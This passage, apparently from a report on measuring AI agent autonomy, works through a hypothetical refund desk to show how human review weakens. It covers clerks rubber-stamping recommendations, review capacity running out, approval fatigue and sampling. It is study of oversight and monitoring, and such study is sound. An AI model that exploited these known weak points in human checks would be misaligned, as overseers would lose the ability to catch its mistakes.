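Even three reviewers may not help much if none of them looks closely. Suppose each refund clerk catches one mistake in 12, as in the worst case for June, and any one clerk can block a payment. Two clerks who miss mistakes independently would catch 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%, of the mistakes, and three would catch about 23%. They would catch fewer if the same plausible mistakes fooled all of them, which the experiment with Dutch police officers suggests is likely. The retailer would do better to begin with justification, because a test would reveal the problem before the retailer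 paid for more reviewers.

### Meaningful human control

Another response is to stop asking whether a person approved the decision. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate over autonomous weapons, but Green notes that its users have never agreed on what it requires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018 that doesn't depend on anyone approving each action. It has two conditions:

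1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
2. *Tracing*: its outcomes can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

At the refund desk, "the system" includes the agent, the clerks and the retailer's rules. Under the tracking condition, refunds should depend on the reasons that matter, such as whether the item was faulty and when the customer returned it. If the agent's error rate has fallen to 1%, the desk may track these reasons better in June than it did in January, even if the clerks contribute almost nothing. If the rate is still 12% and the clerks miss most of the mistakes, the desk tracks them worse than it did in January.

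Tracing is harder for arrangement B to satisfy. A clerk who spends 5 seconds on a claim may understand neither the claim nor how the agent reached its recommendation. The manager is a better candidate, since she chose the agent and can change the rules. But if she believes that the clerks still check every claim carefully, she misunderstands the system. In that case, arrangement B fails the test unless somebody else understands the system, no matter how accurate the agent is.

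It could pass if the manager knew how little the clerks were checking, had tested the agent without them, and accepted responsibility for letting it decide. Arrangement C could pass more easily, because its rule states openly which claims the agent settles. Under the loop categories, a person was in the loop for every claim in June but for only 300 of 2,000 in September, which suggests the opposite.

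One objection is that the test doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. Suppose the manager wants to discourage returns and has the agent refuse any claim with a small error in the paperwork. The desk then responds well to her reasons but badly to those of a customer who has a broken kettle and misspelled a name on the form. Two auditors could apply the test carefully and still disagree about whether the desk passed. The retailer could narrow the disagreement by stating in advance which reasons should decide a refund, but customers might still dispute its choice.

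## Describing and measuring autonomy on continuous scales

The refund desk's clerks came to overturn far fewer recommendations between January and June, but its level of automation and loop category stayed the same. A continuous scale could record such a change, depending on what it measures, because a system can move a short distance along the scale without entering a new category.

### Control and automation as separate scales

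Researchers treated autonomy as a matter of degree long before AI agents. Under *adjustable autonomy*, a system's freedom to act can change while it works, as when a person takes over a difficult maneuver from a robot and then hands control back. In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the person or the machine can take the next step. Engin cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on such interfaces as an early alternative to fixed roles. Neither idea provides a way to measure how far the division of work between person and machine has shifted.

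In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into two continuous dimensions. *Self-sufficiency*, which is close to capability, is a system's ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. In January the refund agent was fairly self-sufficient, since clerks let 88% of its recommendations stand, but it had little self-directedness because it could not pay anyone without approval. An unsupervised robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under the sofa every day is the reverse, because it has more freedom than it can handle.

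Ben Shneiderman's case against levels of automation also rests on a pair of axes. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, plots human control on one axis and computer automation on the other. He illustrates this with four ways to give pain medication in a hospital:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
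| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease |

Control here means power over the result, not approval of every step. Elevator passengers have control because they choose the floor, even though the machine works the doors and coordinates the cars. This definition is useful, but the axis needs to specify whose control it measures, because a single point on Shneiderman's chart can't show different levels of control for different people. In September, for example, the refund desk's manager had a lot of control over small claims because she had set the $100 limit, while the clerks had none.

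Shneiderman's automation axis also measures something other than process autonomy. He groups land mines with clocks and mousetraps, as simple devices low on both axes, but a land mine can wait for years and then explode without anyone's involvement, which is about as much process autonomy as a device can have. He acknowledges that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy.

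### Three continua for authority, autonomy and accountability

Engin's Human-AI Governance framework, which appeared in 2025 and in a revised version in March 2026, starts from three questions that any arrangement has to answer. Each question has its own continuum, and hospitals supply examples for most of them:

| Dimension | Question | Nearer the human end | Nearer the AI end |
|---|---|---|---|
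| Decision authority | Who decides? | A doctor has the final say on a diagnosis | A program trades shares with almost complete authority |
| Process autonomy | How much human involvement does the work need? | A clinician enters every value | A monitor changes how often it collects data as the patient's condition changes |
| Accountability | Who answers for the outcome? | Mainly the clinician | Developers, hospitals, regulators and clinicians share responsibility |

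Engin treats other concerns, such as transparency and fairness, as conditions that affect where an arrangement should be on the three scales, not as separate scales.

Systems can move in either direction between these positions, so the positions are not stages of development. Engin describes several large platforms that let AI dominate content moderation, then brought people back after false positives damaged users' trust. Hospitals often scaled back automated sepsis warnings when staff grew tired of the alerts. Engin also warns that a framework that treats more autonomy as the natural next stage will normalize a trend it should help evaluate. Numbered levels encourage this mistake because level 5 looks like an improvement on level 4.

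A system's position can also change faster on one scale than on another. Many financial firms let AI search for fraud with little supervision but tightly restrict what it may decide. Engin contrasts financial technology, where software runs the process and people make the decisions, with regulatory systems that delegate routine decisions to AI but keep close control of the process. These positions are illustrative and were not measured. The framework also includes thresholds on the scales at which oversight has to change.

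It is less clear what changes along the authority scale. Engin uses "authority" to mean the entitlement to decide, which the refund clerks kept from January to June. But Engin and Hand say a clinical system has high authority "de facto" once doctors rarely override its advice. By that reading, the refund agent may have gained authority by June, although rare overrides alone can't establish that it did.

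The accountability scale in Engin's diagram runs from human-dominant to AI-dominant, but an AI system can't pay compensation or lose its job. In the Air Canada case, the airline had to answer for its chatbot. The number of people and organizations that share accountability does vary, and so does the part of the work each one answers for. A list of who is accountable for what would record this better than a position on a scale.

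### Profiles of the agents themselves

Engin's framework describes a relationship between people and an AI system, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mostly describes the system. The two frameworks share only one dimension, autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other three are efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so their profiles leave out who is accountable for an agent's actions.

They use graded levels instead of true continua. Their six levels of autonomy adapt the car scale, from a system that can act only as its *principal* dictates (the principal is usually the person or group it works for) to one that does everything without oversight. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from no ability to perform a task, through mastery of a single one, to the full range of human cognitive work. They scored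 four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A profile like this can show why the same level of autonomy is harmless in one system and dangerous in another. AlphaGo and Claude both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can use a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are both limited and reliably aligned with human aims.

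Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also discuss a truly continuous measure, *empowerment*, which runs from 0 to 1 and captures how strongly an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. An agent that can only observe scores close to 0. They suggest cutting the scale at 0.33 and 0.67 to separate limited, intermediate and comprehensive impact. An agent at 0.34 would then share a class with one at 0.66 but not with one at 0.32.

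Researchers disagree about how many dimensions to use. Lassiter and Bent use five, including learning and *temporal coherence* (a system's ability to keep its memory, context and intent consistent over time). The right number probably depends on the user. A developer may want to know how well an agent learns, while a court deciding who pays for a mistake needs accountability as a dimension.

### Testing whether the dimensions are independent

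Separate scales are useful only if a system can be high on one and low on another. Engin and Hand claim that authority, autonomy and accountability are separable in theory, although they often vary together in practice. The theoretical claim is easy to test by taking any two of these and looking for systems that are high on the first and low on the second, and for systems that are the reverse.

Engin and Hand describe an algorithm that flags possible fraud for people to review, which has high process autonomy but low authority. Examples of the reverse are harder to find, but we can construct one. Suppose clerks at a housing office type each applicant's details into a program, check every entry and carry the printed score to the next desk, and office rules require everyone to accept the score. The program has low process autonomy because it can do nothing without a person, but it has high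 authority because its score determines who gets a home.

Accountability can also stay the same while the other two change. The retailer answered to its customers for every refund in January and still did in September, when the agent paid 1,700 claims a day on its own. Accountability can change by itself too. If the retailer signed a contract that made the agent's developer cover the cost of wrong payments, the clerks and the agent would go on working as before.

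Shajari builds a similar distinction into software by keeping one record of what an agent may take part in and another of how independently the action may proceed. For example, an administrator could let an agent work on very large trades but allow it only to propose them.

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of four AI systems, the systems mostly rank differently on different dimensions. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on everything else, and Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. But whenever one system scores higher than another on goal complexity, it also scores higher on efficacy.

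That seems to result from the choice of examples. A controller that opens a dam's floodgates when the water reaches a set level has a simple goal and a large physical effect. An agent that plans a whole railway inside a simulation has a complicated goal, but an engineer can undo all its effects by resetting the program.

Dimensions that pass this test are distinct concepts, but they may still be correlated. If authority and process autonomy rise together in nine systems out of ten, a regulator who measures only one can usually infer the other correctly. She will be wrong about cases like the housing office, where frequent human involvement makes the program look less powerful than it is. Engin regards it as a warning sign when the dimensions change together, because an organization that doesn't check each one separately may miss the point at which they diverge.

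### Counting the decisions that wait for a person

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, offer a measure with a clear unit. They study AI agents that design molecules and run chemistry experiments, and sort them into four levels by how much of the scientific work an agent can complete without a compulsory human decision. Agents at the same level may still depend on people to very different degrees, so Li and colleagues suggest also reporting a *human-intervention rate*:

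*R* = *G* / *D*,

where *G* is the number of mandatory human gates and *D* is the number of consequential decisions.

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work can't continue without it. AutoLabs, an agent that writes laboratory procedures, has a mandatory gate because a person must verify each procedure before the instruments run it. Setting limits at the start, monitoring, reviewing the work later and pressing an emergency stop do not count if the agent could carry on without them. The rate therefore covers people in the loop but not people on the loop. If clerks watched a list of pending payments and stopped fifty a day, *R* would not change.

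Suppose each claim at the refund desk counts as one consequential decision. In January (A) and June (B), all 2,000 claims waited for a clerk, so *R* was 2,000/2,000 = 1. In September (C), only 300 waited, so *R* was 300/2,000 = 0.15. If we weight each claim by its value, the September rate is $96,000/$160,000 = 0.60. The rate by claims is useful to a customer who wants to know how likely a person is to look at her refund, and the rate by money to an owner worried about losses.

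The result also depends on what counts as a consequential decision. If the payment and the letter count separately, there are 4,000 decisions a day, and one approval covers two of them. The January rate falls to 0.5 and the September rate to 0.075. If all 12 steps count, the rates are 0.083 and 0.0125. September's rate is 15% of January's whichever count is used, so the retailer can track its own desk over time as long as it keeps counting the same way. It can compare its rate with another company's only if both define a decision the same way.

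*R* is the same in January and June, however the retailer counts, because it measures only whether a claim waits for a clerk, not whether the clerk spends 90 seconds or 5 on it. A continuous scale that measures only formal power can therefore miss this change as completely as the loop categories do.

### Testing what the clerks catch

The retailer can measure the clerks' influence with a *seeded-error test*, in which it adds known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the clerks catch. Suppose the clerks catch 80 of 100 seeded mistakes in January and 15 of another 100 in June.

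Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large. With 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 71% to 87% in January and 9% to 23% in June.

The test also helps explain why the clerks overturned so few recommendations in June. If they overturn only wrong recommendations, dividing the share of claims they overturn by the share of mistakes they catch gives the agent's error rate:

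- January: 12% / 0.80 = 15%
- June: 1% / 0.15 = 6.7%

By these figures, the agent had improved, but the clerks had become much worse at catching its mistakes. In January the agent made about 300 mistakes a day, and the clerks missed 60. In June it made fewer than half as many, about 133, but the clerks missed 113. The June estimate is rough, because the confidence interval runs from about 65 to 195 missed mistakes a day, but the override count alone could not have provided even that range.

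For the test to be fair, the seeded errors should resemble the agent's own, such as confusing two similar coats, because obvious errors would make the clerks look better at catching mistakes than they are. Seeding all 100 in one day might alert the clerks, so five a day for 20 days would be better. The retailer also has to block the payment whenever a clerk approves a seeded error.

Multiplying the intervention rate by the share of seeded errors caught estimates the share of the agent's mistakes that a person stops before payment. Suppose that clerks who again spend 90 seconds on a claim in September still catch 80% of the errors they see, and that mistakes are equally common in large and small claims.

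| | A (January) | B (June) | C (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate, by claims | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Intervention rate, by money | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Share of seeded errors caught | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 (assumed) |
| Share of all mistakes stopped, by claims | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Share of all mistakes stopped, by money | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

In September, the clerks would stop slightly fewer of the agent's mistakes than in June, but they would protect more than three times as much of the money those mistakes put at risk. The September rule took most claims away from the clerks but still increased their influence over the money, because they had used so little of their power in June.

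### The AI Autonomy Coefficient

Some companies have the opposite problem and sell a product as AI while hidden workers do most of the job. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a measure to expose them:

*α* = decisions made by AI alone / all decisions.

A decision counts as made by AI alone if people only check it afterwards or review a sample. When every decision has at most one gate, *α* is 1 − *R*. The refund desk scores 0 in January and June and 0.85 in September. The September score is 0.40 if decisions are weighted by money.

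Mairittha and colleagues argue that a company should not market a system as an AI product if *α* is below 0.5, and they suggest a target of 0.8 before deployment. The retailer's January desk falls well below 0.5, so the retailer would have to call it a human-powered service, even though the agent carried out all 12 steps of every claim and the clerks only approved the results. The coefficient doesn't distinguish a worker who does the AI's job from a supervisor who checks its work. This is a serious gap in a measure that rewards high scores, because a company could raise its score by removing a useful safeguard.

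The coefficient also leaves out how much each decision matters, whether it is correct, who is accountable for it, and whether reviewers catch mistakes. Mairittha and colleagues accept that fields such as medicine and aviation may need much more human oversight whatever the coefficient.

Their procedure for approving a new system uses the same symbol for different quantities. An initial test counts the decisions in which the AI's confidence exceeds a chosen minimum. In a later trial, the AI and a person decide the same tasks separately, and every disagreement counts as a task that needs a human. This trial measures agreement rather than independence, and it assumes that the person is right whenever the two disagree. If clerks had decided the January claims without seeing the agent's recommendations and had disagreed with 12% of them, the desk would have scored 0.88 in the trial and 0 in operation.

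The confusion affects the paper's main result. Mairittha and colleagues report one case study, in which an existing product scored 0.38. Its replacement started at 0.45 and reached 0.85 after three rounds of redesign. But the 0.38 describes the old product in operation, while the 0.85 comes from the agreement trial, so comparing them can't show how much human work the new product saved.

### Measuring capability and measuring shares of work

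The best-known continuous measure of progress in AI agents has nothing to do with permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals from how long people take to do the same tasks, and METR has built a measure on this idea. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of known length and fits a curve of the form

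*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, and it did not consider its June figures robust.

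Time has a true zero, so METR can meaningfully call one horizon twice as long as another. But the horizon measures what a model can do in a test, not what anyone allows it to do at work. If a bank requires approval for each of the model's actions, the horizon stays the same. The hours are a person's working time, not the model's, and the model fails at half the tasks of that length, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can leave the model alone for 16 hours.

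Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to describing a division of work. It grades Anthropic's AI research and development by how large a part Claude plays, then reports what share of the work reaches a given grade. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic was measuring its own work and used its own models to make the ratings.

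Reporting the share of cases past a given level is a good way to avoid averaging ranks, because the share depends only on the order of the levels. For example, the retailer could report that 85% of its claims had moved past the veto level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale by September.

Measured by money, though, the retailer's share would be 40%. Any index of this kind needs a rule for dividing the work into pieces and weighting each piece, and the choice of rule can double the result. The share also hides movement below the chosen level. Whether a system that leads a project has decision authority over it depends on how often its supervisors reject its plans and whether they would notice a bad one.

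### Objections to putting numbers on autonomy

Critics can fairly object that nobody has validated a unit of autonomy. Engin accepts this, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Defenders can reply that a share already has a unit. An intervention rate of 0.15 means that 300 of 2,000 claims wait for a clerk, and an auditor can count them. The rate works well as a count of gates, but the example of June at the refund desk shows that it is a poor measure of who decides. The seeded-error test gives stronger evidence because it measures whether a person changes the outcome, though only for the kinds of mistake the tester included.

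Combining several measures into one score creates another problem, because someone has to choose the weights. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, combines how often an agent starts tasks by itself with how often it consults others. The weights can vary, so a heavily regulated business may emphasize outside control while another emphasizes initiative.

Suppose the score is a weighted average of initiative and independence, where independence is 1 minus the consultation rate. One agent scores 0.9 for initiative and 0.4 for independence, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are 0.65 and 0.70, so the second agent looks more autonomous. If initiative gets 70% of the weight, the totals are 0.75 and 0.62, and the order reverses.

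The best reply is to keep the measures separate, so that a buyer can see both numbers and decide which matters more to her. If a regulator must have a single score, it can publish the weights and show how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. In this example, the first agent leads whenever initiative gets more than about 56% of the weight. Publishing this doesn't make the weights correct, but it lets other people see how much the ranking depends on them.

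Engin also concedes that nobody has tested the framework over the long run, and calls this its most significant limitation. Researchers would have to follow real deployments for years to learn whether positions on the three continua predict where oversight will fail. Engin replies that the framework's predictions are specific enough to test. Defenders could add that levels of automation have a mixed record in experiments, despite decades of use. That is a reason not to prefer levels by default, but it doesn't show managers that the continua are reliable.

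Researchers could usefully test part of the framework on its own. They could record intervention rates and seeded-error results at many refund desks, then check which measure better predicted losses from wrong payments over the following years. If neither measure predicted those losses, companies could stop collecting these data.

The last objection is that numbers can look more precise than the judgments behind them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a risk model for AI agents that includes an autonomy score from 1 to 5. An agent scores 1 if a person must approve every action, 2 if a person can intervene before a timeout, 3 if someone reviews the logs daily, 4 if people see only the exceptions, and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. These descriptions only put agents in order, so a formula that adds or multiplies the scores has the same problem as an average of ranks.

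The refund desk would get the lowest autonomy score, 1, in June, while its clerks were missing 85% of the seeded errors. The model also scores impact from 1 to 10. A 10 describes an agent with direct access to a trading or credit system and no human confirmation. A missing approval step could therefore raise the risk estimate through both the autonomy score and the impact score.

The retailer can easily avoid some false precision by reporting "15 of 100 seeded errors" instead of "an oversight score of 0.150", so that readers can judge how much evidence there is. Li and colleagues use a level for the general description and rates for the detail, which also avoids relying too much on a single number. But rounding and confidence intervals address only uncertainty about a measurement. The intervention rate in June was exactly 1, with no uncertainty, and the retailer needed a different test to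 discover that its clerks were approving most of the agent's mistakes.

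## Gradual shifts and step changes

At the refund desk, the clerks' reviews shrank from 90 seconds to 5 over several months, but the clerks lost responsibility for small claims on a single day in September, when the retailer changed its rule. Most people would call the rule change a step change, but the term has three meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A *step in the system* is a jump in what an AI system can do or is allowed to do. For example, the refund agent could not pay a $60 claim by itself under the old rule, but it could from the first day of the new one.

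A *step in oversight* happens when something grows gradually until a method of checking no longer works. If a few more claims arrive each day, there will be a first day when ten clerks can't review them all properly, even though the agent hasn't changed since the day before.

A *step in the law* is a legal duty that begins at a boundary between categories. The EU's AI Act, as Engin summarizes it, regulates high-risk systems heavily but requires only transparency from limited-risk ones. Two systems on either side of that boundary may work in nearly the same way.

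### How people hand over more work

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy has some of the most detailed evidence of gradual change. The researchers analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The 998,481 tool calls they sampled from the API cover more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't trace how one action led to the next. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

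The share of sessions with automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience, without any sudden jump. It may have risen partly because people who dislike working this way gave up early.

The researchers also measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

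This growth continued smoothly as new models came out. Anthropic argues that if capability alone had driven it, each release would have produced a jump, so growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product probably contributed. That is plausible, but users may also need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would smooth out a real jump in ability. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

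Minutes are also an imperfect guide to authority. A faster model can do the same work with the same freedom in a shorter turn.

A smooth average can consist of many individual steps. Each user either switches on automatic approval for a session or doesn't, and the curve is gradual because thousands of people make the change at different times. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 177,436 public tools for AI agents. Some tools only read or analyze information, while "action" tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The share of use that went to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool. A regulator who watches the whole market will see a gradual rise in these figures, even though each office that gives its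 agent a payment tool does so on a particular day.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. This could be less oversight or a different kind.

The approvals that users give up may have offered little protection. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of requests for permission. It also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was asked once during a session to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so people with something to lose might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, but Willison, an outside commentator, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real.

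People seem to keep more control over what the agent sets out to do than over how it does it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users who seemed expert in the task prompted about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with 5 for novices.

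But counting interruptions overstates how much supervision they provide. In the Anthropic study from February, 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because people had all the help they needed. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, so if their reasons are the same as everyone else's, they supply corrections or context in only about 3% of turns. An interruption also prevents harm only if it arrives before the action takes effect.

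The evidence therefore favors a different kind of oversight, which suits work that people can inspect and redo but protects less well against a single destructive command. Researchers could test this by planting harmful steps in the work of experienced users, asking some to approve each action and others to watch and interrupt, and comparing how many harmful steps each group stopped.

### When ten clerks run out of hours

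A step in oversight can arrive without any change in people's habits. If *N* claims arrive each day, a proper review takes *t* seconds and the clerks have *H* seconds between them, they can review every claim properly only when

*N* × *t* ≤ *H*.

Ten clerks who each work six hours a day have 216,000 seconds in total. At 90 seconds a claim, they can review 216,000 / 90 = 2,400 claims a day.

| Claims per day | Seconds available for each | Share that clerks can review for 90 seconds |
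|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 108 | 100% |
| 2,400 | 90 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 72 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 54 | 60% |

Suppose the retailer starts with 2,000 claims a day and the number grows by 50 a week. After eight weeks the desk is at capacity. In the ninth week the retailer can no longer truthfully promise that every claim gets a 90-second review, although neither the agent nor the clerks have changed.

The damage grows gradually, even though the promise fails all at once. In January the agent was wrong about 15% of claims, and the clerks caught 80% of its mistakes. At those rates, every 100 extra claims add 3 missed mistakes, up to the 2,400 claims a day that the clerks can review. Above that limit, every 100 extra claims add 15, because nobody reviews them. The total is 72 missed mistakes a day at 2,400 claims and 312 at 4,000. It rises faster above 2,400 but doesn't jump there, so a manager who watches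 only the losses will notice nothing unusual on the day the desk reaches capacity.

The limit also depends on how many clerks the desk has, not on the AI system. Each new clerk raises it by 240 claims, so 17 clerks could review all 4,000.

Something similar happened at a real software firm, where He, Agarwal and colleagues studied 802 developers for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started to use AI, then kept growing and approached the target in the tenth month.

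By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review had overtaken human review in coverage, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often than before. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost attention, or human review may never have caught many mistakes. The missed mistakes may also have been of a kind that takes longer to surface.

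Some developers want to end human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person should remain accountable and take part in every step of the review. If the volume of code keeps growing, they will need more reviewers or a way to choose what people read.

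### Checking a sample

With 4,000 claims a day, the retailer's ten clerks can spend 54 seconds on each claim or review a random 2,400 for the full 90 seconds. The random sample would catch 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of the agent's mistakes. Shorter reviews are better only if clerks catch more than 48% of mistakes in 54 seconds. The retailer can measure this by planting known errors among the claims.

A sample can also measure how often the agent is wrong, and this takes far fewer reviews. Suppose the clerks check 400 random claims in ten hours and find no mistakes. The agent could still be making some. To find the highest error rate *e* that is reasonably consistent with a clean sample, we set the chance of such a sample at 5%:

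(1 − *e*)^400 = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 0.75%.

On 4,000 claims, that is 30 mistakes a day, assuming the clerks recognize every mistake they see. If they recognize only 80%, the limit rises to about 37.

Sampling works best on mistakes that repeat. If the agent mishandles ten gift-card refunds a day and the clerks check one claim in ten, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that they miss all fifty over five days is only about 0.5%. But they have a 90% chance of missing a one-time wrong payment of $5,000.

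The retailer should therefore review every large claim and sample the rest. If 15% of the 4,000 claims are for $100 or more, reviewing those 600 takes 15 hours. The remaining 45 hours are enough to review 1,800 of the 3,400 smaller claims. Engin also recommends setting triggers that send unusual cases to a full review, and regularly adjusting the sampling rate as performance changes, because a sample shows how the agent performed at the time of the check. If the developer updates the model on Tuesday, a clean sample from Monday is weak evidence about Wednesday's payments.

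### Engin's four main thresholds

The move from full review to sampling is one of four main thresholds in Engin's framework. At each, gradual movement along the scales makes the existing form of oversight inadequate, so that people need a different one:

| Threshold | What changes | Engin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People check samples instead of every output | A tax authority audits some of its automated decisions |
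| Process to outcome | People rely on tested results instead of following how the system works | A court replaces explainable rules with a statistical model |
| Information to authority | The system makes decisions instead of informing them | A medical system moves from information to recommendations, then decides standard cases |
| Individual to collective | People have to trust a network of systems instead of one | A city's transport, energy and emergency systems start to coordinate |

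Engin draws the thresholds as points where the difficulty of maintaining trust rises sharply, but the drawing is illustrative and contains no measurements. Some thresholds look like real discontinuities, while others are convenient points along a gradual change.

**Verification to delegation.** The refund desk example suggests that this shift puts an abrupt limit on what people can promise, but changes only the slope of the losses. Where it occurs depends on staffing and on how much risk people accept, and Engin expects healthcare to keep checking everything for longer than finance. The retailer could test for a discontinuity at a particular desk by comparing the share of mistakes that clerks stop just before and just after it starts sampling. A steady decline would fit the calculation above. A sudden drop would show that the change of method did extra damage, perhaps because clerks relaxed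 once they no longer had to check everything.

**Process to outcome.** This threshold is mostly a point on a continuum. A clerk can follow a rule with five conditions, struggles with one that has fifty, and cannot follow every calculation in a large neural network. Researchers could explain systems of increasing complexity to experts, then ask them to predict what each system will do in new cases. If the predictions get steadily worse, the threshold is a matter of convention, but if they suddenly get much worse at some level of complexity, it is real. A hospital can still cross the threshold in one day by replacing a rule-based program with a neural network, but the change is then sudden because the hospital switched systems.

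When an AI system moves from providing information to exercising authority, its formal authority changes in a step, but its actual influence can grow gradually. An auditor can date the formal change by finding the first payment that went out without approval. Engin and Hand describe a gradual change in credit-scoring programs, which lenders introduced as decision support but which came to make the decisions in practice as reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

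An employer could track how much the agent influences clerks' decisions by hiding its recommendation in a random set of claims each month. If clerks agree with the agent on 85% of claims when they can't see its recommendation and on 99% when they can, the recommendation changes the outcome of about 14 claims in 100. A gap that widens month by month would suggest a gradual shift, while one that opens in a single month would suggest a step change, perhaps caused by a new instruction from management.

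**Individual to collective.** Here a smooth change can produce a true discontinuity in how the systems behave. Suppose each action by one agent prompts, on average, *r* further actions by other agents. If *r* is below 1, a single action eventually leads to

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

actions in total, counting the first. That is 2 actions when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* reaches 1, the total no longer has a limit, and above 1 a chain can keep growing until something outside it intervenes. A company could approach that point by connecting a few more agents each week.

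Stein gives the example of financial agents that cause a bank run by all withdrawing money at once. In March 2026 Stein considered such risks mostly theoretical. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that agents can act together on a large scale, but not that they had crossed such a threshold. Researchers could look for one by adding agents to a simulation a few at a time and recording how long the chains of actions become, though many networks may never come near one.

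### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Engin also expects jumps in what AI models can do, and cites *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which describes abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can hide steady progress. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how close they were to correct, the improvement looked gradual.

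The refund agent's 12 steps illustrate the effect. Suppose it completes each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a claim counts as correct only if all 12 steps are. The share of correct claims is then *p*^12:

| Steps completed correctly | Claims completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

Between 70% and 80%, the agent seems to learn almost nothing, and between 90% and 99% it seems to improve suddenly. If the retailer also counts an agent as "able to process refunds" once it gets half of the claims right, the label changes between 94% and 95%, even though the agent has hardly changed.

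The rapid rise in correct claims in the second column is still real. It matters to a customer because she wants the right refund, not eleven correct steps out of twelve. But it doesn't show that the model itself changed suddenly inside.

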